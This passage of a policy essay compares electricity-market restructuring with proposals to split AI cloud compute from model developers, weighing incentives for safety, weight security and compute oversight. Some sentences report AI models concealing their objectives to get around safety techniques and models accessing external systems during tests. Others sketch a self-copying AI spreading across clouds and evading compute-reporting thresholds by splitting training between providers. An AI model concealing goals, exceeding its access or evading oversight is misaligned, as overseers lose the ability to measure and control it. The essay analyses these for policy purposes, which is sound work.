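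Industry experts draft each standard, and companies and other interested groups vote on it. If it wins two-thirds of the weighted vote and NERC's board adopts it, it goes to FERC. FERC can approve the standard, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write the text. Regional bodies under NERC audit companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The rules bind merchant generators, wires companies, system operators and integrated utilities alike.

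The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. In 2009 Florida Power & Light, an integrated utility, agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that began after one of its engineers switched off protective equipment. The fine was large for the industry, but it was less than 1% of the lowest estimate of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States.

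It is hard to tell how much the mandatory rules improved reliability, partly because they took effect across the country at once, leaving no comparison group. Counts of violations are a poor guide, because companies report many of their own and the rules keep changing. The US has not had a blackout on the scale of 2003 in the 19 years since the rules took effect. But if such a blackout comes once every 20 years on average, there was a nearly 40% chance of avoiding one for that long even if the rules had no effect. The drop in transmission risk that Giberson and Hartman report covers only 2018 to 2022, more than ten years after the rules took effect.

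The law does not let NERC or FERC set a required amount of generating capacity or order anyone to build plants or lines. The process can also be slow. The national requirement for winter plans came twelve years after the Texas freeze of 2011.

### An operator with nothing to lose

Joskow, like Zycher, objects that non-profit operators have no equity at risk. If an operator makes an expensive mistake, no shareholder loses money, and if FERC fines it, it generally has to recover the cost from the companies and customers who use the grid. Managers get blamed for a blackout but rarely for buying too many reserves, so they may well be too cautious with other people's money rather than careless.

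The companies an operator supervises also help write its rules. In PJM, members vote in five sectors, including generators, transmission owners and large customers, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the sector-weighted vote. Two sectors can block a proposal if they oppose it unanimously, because the other three can supply only 60%. PJM's board can take some proposals to FERC without the members' approval, but a company that profits from an existing rule still has many chances to delay a new one.

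An American operator also can't build what it thinks the grid needs. It can plan a transmission line, hold an auction for capacity or pay an old plant to postpone closing, but someone else has to invest.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, does not have two of these weaknesses. It owns the high-voltage grid, so it can build equipment, and its parent company, Redeia, has shareholders who can lose money. It does not own the mainland's power plants. At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the outage affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours.

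The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first of its kind in Europe to be caused by high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out the findings of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators. Voltage rises when a grid has more reactive power than it needs. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while power plants and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. In the half hour before the blackout, Spanish and French operators had calmed two episodes of oscillation, partly by cutting Spain's exports. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

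Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbs 20 units for every 100 megawatts it produces, a cut of 500 megawatts removes 100 units of absorption when the grid needs more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Within 21 seconds, plants producing another 1,655 megawatts had disconnected, as each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off the next.

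Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it was meant for shortages of generation. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

The panel found weaknesses on every side:

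- Red Eléctrica switched its shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Several large conventional plants supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, the minimum under Spanish rules.
- Safety equipment at some plants disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules permitted.
- The rules let the grid operate at up to 435 kilovolts, but some plants only had to stay connected up to that same level.

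pv magazine adds that the operators could not see in real time how far the plants were falling short on reactive power.

### A duty without a price

Spain's written rules required voltage support, but according to the panel, a conventional plant that missed the 75% rule faced no economic consequence. Renewable plants had even less incentive to provide it. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, reports that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability. Renewable energy associations, in a statement carried by Strategic Energy Europe, say the law did not let these plants take part in voltage control.

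Spain changed the rule in June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. The country's energy secretary later suggested that the change had taken years because some companies may not have wanted it (Vélez, 2026, *El Gobierno atribuye el retraso de la CNMC en la norma clave*). The government has reasons to blame others, but critics of how American grid operators are governed would expect this kind of delay.

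An integrated utility could have ordered its own plants to change their settings, but it might not have done so. FirstEnergy owned the plants around Cleveland in 2003 and still failed to get enough reactive power from them. An integrated utility also could not have controlled the many small rooftop solar systems that disconnected in Spain. The panel's remedies, none of which requires common ownership, are automatic switching of reactors, active voltage control by generators, and regulators who back the rules with incentives and penalties.

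More rules alone might not help. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC, warns that companies can use excessively detailed rules as a pretext for not fully meeting their wider legal duties. It also found that in some areas it was unclear which public body had the power to update the rules.

Restoring power exposed another coordination problem. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local plants failed, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to supervise the restart plants more closely and warns that nobody has fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

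### Who was responsible?

The large generators blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of their association says Red Eléctrica scheduled the year's lowest level of conventional generation that day and had not acted on repeated warnings about voltage. Red Eléctrica insists it met its obligations, according to Europa Press' *Red Eléctrica dice que cumplió sus obligaciones el día del apagón* (2026). The European panel deliberately assigned no liability. The dispute fits Wolak's complaint that restructuring lets each company blame another.

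Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has opened dozens of cases over the blackout and is judging companies under rules it helped to write. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists three "very serious" cases, against Redeia, Iberdrola and a nuclear operator. CNMC (2026) says that opening a case does not mean a company caused the blackout. The first proposed fines, for minor breaches, can't exceed €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to finish about fifty cases in March 2027 but is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

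The regulator cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84% because of forecasting errors and a steep rise in the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). An operator with money at stake isn't always safer, because if its pay falls whenever it runs extra plants as a precaution, it has a reason to run fewer.

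### Britain's public operator

Britain separated the grid's operator from the owner of the lines. National Grid, a listed company, owns the transmission lines in England and Wales, and until 2024 one of its subsidiaries also operated the system for all of Great Britain. On 1 October 2024 the government bought that subsidiary for £630 million and turned it into the National Energy System Operator, a public body.

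The government separated the grid operator from its parent, National Grid, mainly because of a conflict of interest. The operator advises on what the grid needs, and National Grid earned a return on building new lines. If a £100 million line and a £60 million contract with a battery owner would solve the same problem, the operator should recommend the contract, but National Grid would profit from the line. The government also wanted one body to plan electricity and gas together.

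The new operator is publicly owned, so it has no private equity at risk and Joskow's objection still applies. But it can criticise the owner of the lines more freely. After a substation fire closed Heathrow Airport in March 2025, the operator reported that National Grid had known since 2018 of a warning sign in the equipment that probably started the fire, and had not fixed the equipment.

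## Which layers of the AI industry would be separated, and what do they resemble in electricity?

The companies that rent out computing power also sell AI models that compete with their customers' models. Proposals to split the AI industry start from this conflict of interest, which is like the one that led Britain to separate the grid's operator from National Grid.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

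*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers. The lowest is chips, which companies such as Nvidia design and TSMC manufactures. In the second layer, cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent them out. In the third, model developers collect data, train a model and let others use it. The top layer is applications, the products people see. In the paper's 2024 example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a joke is using an application that calls on OpenAI's GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on chips from Nvidia and TSMC.

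Cloud companies sell infrastructure services, which provide processors, storage and networks. They also sell platform services, which add tools for customers to run their own programs, and software services, which are finished products such as email in a web browser. A law separating compute from models has to classify each of these services as one or the other.

### Where the proposals draw the line

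Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it and treat computing power as a commodity open to all users, "like electricity". Chips and clouds could stay together if regulators thought that worked better. They mainly worry that a cloud owner will favour its own products, as American railways could favour their own goods until a 1906 law stopped them carrying most of these. They prefer separation to an equal-treatment rule because a regulator can check who owns a business more easily than it can detect unfair treatment. They also see a use for equal-treatment rules, since a separate cloud company could still refuse or overcharge customers.

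*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns the idea into a draft bill. Twelve months after the bill became law, a company that sells infrastructure or platform services could no longer own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software services. The two businesses could not share directors or staff. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations.

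The bill would probably also force Amazon to separate its shop from its cloud, because the shop uses AI. But the bill exempts private clouds, which serve only their owner, so Meta could go on building data centres for its own models. A company with both models and spare chips could also keep both by no longer renting chips to others, which would leave independent developers with fewer suppliers.

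In May 2025 the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposed that the dominant technology companies sell their whole cloud businesses. It targets favouritism, and also the use of other products, such as operating systems, to lock customers into a cloud. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible lines:

- keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build
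- making the largest technology companies sell their clouds
- keeping developers of foundation models out of other AI markets
- stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers

None of these proposals works out how separation would change spending on AI model safety, though they address related subjects. The Open Markets Institute wants a regulator to audit and stress-test clouds. Ramzanali worries about outages and cyberattacks, and cites security experts who think the cloud market gives its largest companies too little reason to compete on security. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that making cloud companies liable for what customers do could push them to screen those customers. They also suggest that competition might improve the accuracy and privacy of applications, but that argument is about quality customers notice, such as whether a program gives wrong answers. Customers can't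 tell whether the developer tested the program for its ability to help with biological weapons.

### The case against separation

The objection about investment has some legal support. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which Narechania and Sitaraman discuss, the US Supreme Court warned that forcing a company to share its facilities "may lessen the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest". The case concerned forced sharing, but much of the reasoning also applies to forced separation. A company that builds a data centre partly for its own models is sure of at least one large customer, and it keeps any profit from those models. A separate owner collects only rent, like the network owner in Buehler and colleagues' model.

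Separation could also affect safety. Suppose better security at a data centre costs $40 million and would prevent expected losses of $10 million to the cloud company and $60 million to the developer whose model could be stolen. A company that owned both businesses would pay for it. A separate cloud company would not, unless the developer contributed at least $30 million. The developer would then have to check work inside buildings it does not control.

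Separation could also leave developers short of money. A developer that rents its computing may owe a fixed amount regardless of its sales. Suppose it takes in $100, owes $50 for computing and spends $40 on everything else. If its revenue falls to $80, it must cut that other spending by a quarter, to $30, to break even. Safety testing is one thing it could cut without customers noticing. If a large company owned both the developer and the chips, it could cover the loss for a year or two, or find another use for the chips.

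Narechania and Sitaraman reply that integration discourages investment too, because investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform might crush. They also attribute much of the growth in internet services to rules that kept carriers separate from those services. These are good reasons to expect more new products from separation, but they don't resolve the point about security, which depends on whether the two companies can write and enforce a contract.

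### Who owns and who rents in late 2026

Google, Microsoft and Amazon operate in all four layers. SpaceX rents out chips and has its own AI business. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on other companies' data centres, so part of the industry is already separated in a sense, though model developers and data centre owners have many ties.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to Ramzanali, the commission found that the partnerships combined equity stakes, revenue sharing, some control rights, exclusivity, commitments to spend money on the partner's cloud, and information sharing. Cloud companies gave partners better prices. One company moved a start-up back in the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner, which is the kind of favouritism the proposals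 are meant to end.

Exclusivity was common in 2025. Among the large clouds, only Microsoft's offered OpenAI's GPT-5 as a built-in service, and only Google's offered Gemini. Stargate, a data-centre venture whose investors included Oracle and OpenAI, was meant to serve only OpenAI. Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely, and trains and runs its models on four kinds of chip. It spent years on software that moves work between them, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

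Anthropic's ties are unusually visible because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, and later amendments set out what the company owes and to whom. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. These shares earn dividends, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that they generally carry no votes.

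Anthropic, in turn, must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion even if it doesn't use their computing capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. The Amazon commitment runs until April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which also reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. So the same few companies supply Anthropic's computing, own shares in it, sell its models and compete with it.

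Investments and purchases are often agreed together. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

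Some of the large contracts can be ended at short notice. Anthropic has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. But according to the investment site inter.capital, a deal for up to $45 billion of computing from Colossus, SpaceX's data-centre complex, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. A competitor could therefore withdraw a large amount of computing in about three months.

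Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its filing, which Forlini quotes as warning that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about Anthropic that help them compete. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing computing in data centres that other companies will build and manage for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Its own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

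Ramzanali's bill might not make Amazon sell its shares in Anthropic. One test of control is a stake of 25%, and Amazon would reach only 23.8% if it converted all the notes it holds into shares. But the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which includes access to competitively sensitive information, and Anthropic says its suppliers may have such access. If lawyers read the clause broadly, even an ordinary supply contract might count as a beneficial interest, and the bill would need a clearer definition.

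### Safety work at each layer

A model's developer does most of the work on its safety, but some of that work needs the compute provider, the company that supplies the chips and data centres. One example is protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards.

| Work | Model developer | Compute provider |
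|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | designs and runs the tests | supplies computing |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | does the training | supplies computing |
| Securing model weights | limits access by its staff and software | protects buildings, hardware and networks |
| Monitoring use | screens requests and answers | tracks how much computing each customer uses |
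| Cutting off access | suspends users or withdraws the model | suspends a customer's computing |

Application companies can screen their users and limit what an AI system may do on its own. Chip designers can build security features into the hardware.

After a split, the developer would still test and train its models, though the amount of money it has for this work could change. A split would affect the security of the weights more directly, because both companies would have to protect them and a thief would need to find a weakness at only one. Who can cut off access depends on whether the developer has published the weights. If anyone can download them, the developer can no longer suspend a user, and only whoever controls the computers can stop the model from running.

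### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers four duties: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. It compares these duties to those of banks, which must identify customers and help stop money laundering.

Providers already know who pays the bill and how hard the chips are working. From this they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. They can also estimate the amount of computing:

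operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose a customer uses 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If the law required a report above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider would know from its own records that the customer had passed the limit. But if the customer split the work equally between two providers, each would see about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations and neither would report it. Heim and colleagues list evasion as an unsolved problem.

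A provider can't see what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Developers have good reason to refuse that access to a company that sells competing models. They might refuse a provider that doesn't sell models less often, which favours separation. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

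Their proposal also covers companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. Such a company would be checking itself. With separation, another company would hold the records, but it might be reluctant to act on them. Anthropic has promised Google $121.3 billion, and few suppliers would willingly cut off such a customer. Ramzanali's bill would also give a separate provider less to do, since it keeps identity checks on foreign customers but drops a proposed duty to report the training of large models.

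### Compute as the wires, or as the power plant

Advocates of separation usually think of compute as the wires. A cloud is costly to duplicate, many competitors depend on it, and its owner can favour its own business. Model developers are then like power plants, which need the network to reach customers. But a data centre also resembles a power plant. It uses expensive equipment to produce something that customers buy in bulk, and its owner must build it years before knowing demand. The model developer is then closer to an electricity retailer, which buys power and resells it.

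| | Compute as the wires | Compute as the power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud company | wires utility | merchant generator |
| Model developer | power plant owner | retailer |
| Main danger after a split | poor upkeep of the network | capacity held back or never built |
| Closest evidence on compute | wires spending after divestiture, New Zealand's split, British payments for quality | California, Texas in 2021, PJM's capacity market |
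| Closest evidence on model safety | nuclear reactors after divestiture | almost none |

Comparing compute to power plants instead of wires can reverse the forecast. Cicala found that American utilities invested more in their wires after giving up their plants. If compute is like the wires, this suggests that a separate cloud company would invest plenty, perhaps too much. Yozwiak found that divested fossil-fuel plants ended up smaller than they would have been under regulation. If compute is like the plants, a split might leave the industry with less computing capacity and less in reserve for a sudden rise in demand.

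The remedies differ too. A rule of equal treatment is the remedy for a wires owner that favours some customers, but it would not have helped California, where generators charged every buyer the same inflated price. A contract to deliver a set quantity at a set price would have helped. California's utilities were ruined because they bought power at a changing price and sold it at a fixed one. The large contracts Anthropic already has should protect it from that squeeze, but it owes fixed sums and its customers can leave, so a fall in demand would hurt it more than a shortage would.

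The wires comparison is more useful for the safety of the models themselves. In it, the developer is like a reactor's owner, who runs the dangerous equipment and loses money when it stops. In the other comparison the developer is a retailer, and electricity retailers do hardly any safety work, so their record is of little use here. The reactor comparison also applies to securing weights, because a reactor's owner relies on another company's grid for cooling power, much as a developer relies on another company's data centre. Tsai's study of grid faults suggests that this dependence can become riskier when a new operator takes over the network.

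## Where does the comparison between electricity and AI break down?

A finding about electricity applies to AI only if its cause also exists in AI. For example, reactor owners have a reason to invest in safety because shutdowns are expensive, but the owner of a dangerous AI model may keep earning money from it. The table lists what would have to be true of AI for six mechanisms from electricity to work the same way.

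| Mechanism in electricity | Condition for it to work in AI |
|---|---|
| Divided benefits: an owner ignores losses that fall on another owner | A safety measure protects both companies, and they can't agree on who pays |
| Lost sales: an owner maintains a plant because breakdowns cost it income | An unsafe model earns less than a safe one |
| Long-term contracts in place of common ownership | The companies can specify what each must deliver, and both can keep their promises |
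| Penalties for non-performance | Someone can detect a failure, trace it to a company and collect the money |
| A central coordinator | One body has the information and authority to make companies act together |
| A standing safety regulator | An agency can inspect models and stop a company from using them |

### Contracts in place of ownership

Divided benefits matter most for the security of model weights, which the developer and the data centre's owner both have to protect. They matter less for testing, because the developer gets any commercial benefit from the tests whether or not it owns the chips. A split would therefore not change the incentive to test much, unless it left the developer with less money or made delays more expensive.

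Long-term contracts already finance much of computing. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies can finance the buildings and chips because Anthropic has promised to pay for them. Few buyers were willing to make such promises to investors in Texas power plants. So it seems that some companies would build data centres without also owning a model, at least while demand is growing.

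These promises depend on the developer's income, which is much less certain. According to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract in June, compared with at least $475 billion of committed cloud purchases. Anthropic is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If demand fell before it succeeded, the data centre owners' largest tenant might be unable to pay them.

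### A dangerous model can sell well

A power plant can't sell electricity when it breaks down, but the ability that makes a model dangerous may be what customers are paying for. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to a company securing its own programs and to a criminal attacking someone else's. Preventing the criminal use brings in no additional sales, just as the reactor repair had no effect on output.

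Outages are also easy to count. Ofgem can multiply the minutes customers spend without power by a price, but AI safety has no comparable unit. Developers use thresholds instead. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes thresholds for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, which determine the protections a model needs. A company can use a threshold to decide when to add protection, but the threshold doesn't measure how much harm the protection prevents.

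Measuring AI models may also become harder because, unlike electricity meters, they may behave differently when they are being checked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company expects that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result".

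Customers notice a power cut immediately, but outsiders often learn of an AI incident only if the developer discloses it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus described incidents in which four models accessed external systems during security tests. A regulator that relied on such disclosures might penalise the most honest company even if another company were more dangerous.

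Some safety failures do reduce sales. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and they have good reason to avoid a model that ignores instructions or damages their files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a reputation for responsible practices attracts employees and sometimes customers, which leads competitors to copy those practices. Amodei runs Anthropic and bases this largely on his own experience of recruiting. The argument is plausible for practices that employees and customers can see. A regulator could require specific work on dangers they can't see, as Ofgem does for protection against storms.

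### Harm to people who aren't customers

Electricity customers pay for a reliable supply and suffer when it fails, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model, so they can't protect themselves by switching to a safer one. Power companies can also harm people who aren't their customers. Most of the demand lost in the 2003 blackout was outside FirstEnergy's Ohio system, and a reactor accident would harm neighbours who buy their power elsewhere. Nuclear safety is therefore a better comparison for these AI harms than ordinary power cuts are.

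Courts could make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to the value of its assets and insurance. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. One precaution lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and another lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by the same amount. Each precaution is worth $100 million to the developer, but the second is worth $1 billion to society.

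Integration may therefore have an advantage. If a parent company with $400 billion of assets owned the developer and had to pay for the damage, the second precaution would be worth $400 million to it. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because a parent company can put its AI business in a subsidiary and is not normally liable for the subsidiary's debts. A law could also require separate developers to contribute to a common fund, as reactor owners do.

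Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and thinks neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much of Amodei's strategy but agrees on this point.

### Unregulated prices and a race to release

Cloud companies do not earn the regulated return that wires utilities earn, which helps explain Cicala's finding on wires investment. Ramzanali describes the cloud market as unregulated, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of it. Without a regulated return, a separate cloud company would invest only as much as it expected to recover in rent.

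Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the structure of the AI industry is already stable enough to regulate, even though the technology changes quickly. They warn that waiting would give the dominant companies time to entrench their power. If a law controlled cloud prices as well as ownership, cloud companies would become more like wires utilities and might overspend, as those utilities tend to do. Model developers would still compete to release new products.

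That race has no close equivalent in electricity. If a merchant generator opens a new plant a month late, it loses a month's sales, but its power is still as useful as anyone else's. An AI model released late may already be out of date. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic removed a pause commitment from its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

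Separation is partly meant to make it easier for new developers to rent chips, which might intensify the race among AI developers. But integrated companies race too, and Google would have competitors even without separation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies competing for market share should police themselves at all. A delay required of every developer would set each of them back less than a delay it chose alone, because competitors could not use the time to get ahead.

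AI models, unlike power plants, can also be copied. A regulator can close a reactor, but nobody can recall a model once its weights have been published or stolen and copied. Penalties after the event, such as the ones PJM charges, are therefore less useful for AI than checks before release.

### Less need for a control room

The layers of the AI industry are more loosely connected than the plants and lines of a grid. A failure at one cloud company cuts off its customers but does not normally shut down other clouds. Ramzanali notes that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services, and that customers with a lot of data can't quickly move it to another provider. Separate owners should still find it easier to coordinate in AI than in electricity.

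An AI system that copied itself from one cloud to another would be an exception, because every provider would have to stop it at about the same time. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could disable a system behaving like a computer worm. To coordinate the providers, someone would need to receive warnings from all of them and have the authority to act, which MISO lacked in 2003.

### No regulator with the power to close a model

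The United States has no agency that can shut down an unsafe AI model as the NRC can shut down a reactor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

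The AI accord may not stay voluntary, just as NERC's original rules did not. The White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

AI companies could supervise each other, as reactor owners do through INPO. They might have a similar motive if they believed one disaster would lead governments to stop everyone's work. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could find problems a company had missed or hidden. But unless the law protects their access, a company can presumably withdraw it when it is most inconvenient for the company.

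### Who pays for a delayed launch?

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that would bring in $500 million a month. Its testers find that users can easily get around a safeguard, and fixing and retesting the model will take a month. The chips reserved for the model cost $200 million a month in loan payments, plus $40 million for electricity and upkeep when they are running. If a cloud company owns the chips, it charges the developer $240 million a month, just enough to cover its costs. If the developer launched immediately, it would therefore make a profit of $260 million a month, whoever owned the chips.

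Assume that the month's sales are lost for good and that the chips stand idle. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Developer's result if it waits | Cost of waiting to developer | Cost of waiting to cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the chips | −200 | 460 | none |
| Developer owes a fixed rent | −240 | 500 | −40 (a saving) |
| Developer pays only for use | 0 | 260 | 200 |

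The delay costs $460 million in total under every arrangement, and the contract only determines who pays. Owning the chips saves the developer just $40 million compared with a fixed rent, because it still has to repay its loans. Paying only for use saves the developer much more, because the cloud company then bears the cost of the idle chips. The cloud company would probably charge more in normal months to make up for that risk.

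Suppose that releasing the flawed model would cost the developer an expected $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost other people $3 billion. Waiting would be better for society. But a developer that cared only about profit would release the model if it owned the chips or owed a fixed rent, and would wait if it paid only for use. An owner would also wait if it could rent out its idle chips for $100 million after electricity costs, because waiting would then cost it $360 million, less than the $400 million it would expect to lose by releasing the model.

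As with the flood wall, ownership changes the decision only within a narrow range. The $3 billion of harm to other people matters far more, but neither structure makes the developer account for it.

Fixed payments are more dangerous for a developer that is short of cash. With $1 billion in the bank and no other income, the developer in the example could pay a fixed rent for about four months, or the loans on its own chips for about five. A large company with other businesses could keep paying for much longer. This advantage comes from a rich parent rather than from owning data centres, but separation might deprive a developer of both.

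Anthropic tested part of this argument on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

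Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, six weeks would cost

$9.7 billion × 6 ÷ 26 = $2.2 billion

The delay probably wasted much less than $2.2 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) explains that it applied only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so other research could use the chips. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) notes that the company also continued to sell its existing models. Even the full $2.2 billion would be less than 2% of the $131 billion the company had on hand according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

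So a developer that rents nearly all its computing can afford to delay a model, and investors don't always punish it. But Anthropic was unusually rich, and one morning's share price is weak evidence. Anthropic also postponed training a model, which is easier than holding back a finished one that customers are ready to buy. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. A longer delay would be a harder test, because competitors would have more time to get ahead.

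### What a separation law could include

Electricity provides evidence about what can go wrong without certain safeguards. Whether the same safeguards would work for AI is mostly inference.

| Provision | Evidence from electricity | Inference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name a company responsible for each task | In 2003, unclear authority weakened the backup to FirstEnergy | Unclear duties would leave gaps in the security of weights |
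| Make standards enforceable | Many Texas plant owners ignored voluntary advice about cold weather | Developers would ignore some voluntary standards when compliance was expensive |
| Require incident reports | Records of small incidents let researchers compare reactors before and after divestiture | Small AI incidents would give some warning of larger ones |
| Set penalties that companies can pay | PJM's penalties after Elliott led to disputes and a one-third reduction | Smaller fines for detectable breaches would work better than huge fines after a disaster |

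The law could make the developer responsible to the public for the entire job of securing its model's weights, and let it recover money from a careless cloud company. The developer chooses the cloud company, so it can refuse one that won't accept inspections. The cloud company should still have its own duty to protect its buildings and hardware, because a developer may have few others to choose from.

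Standards would need to apply before release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing and a power to block models whose abilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic itself will try only 14 days. The difference shows why a company might adopt a weaker rule on its own than the one it supports for the whole industry.

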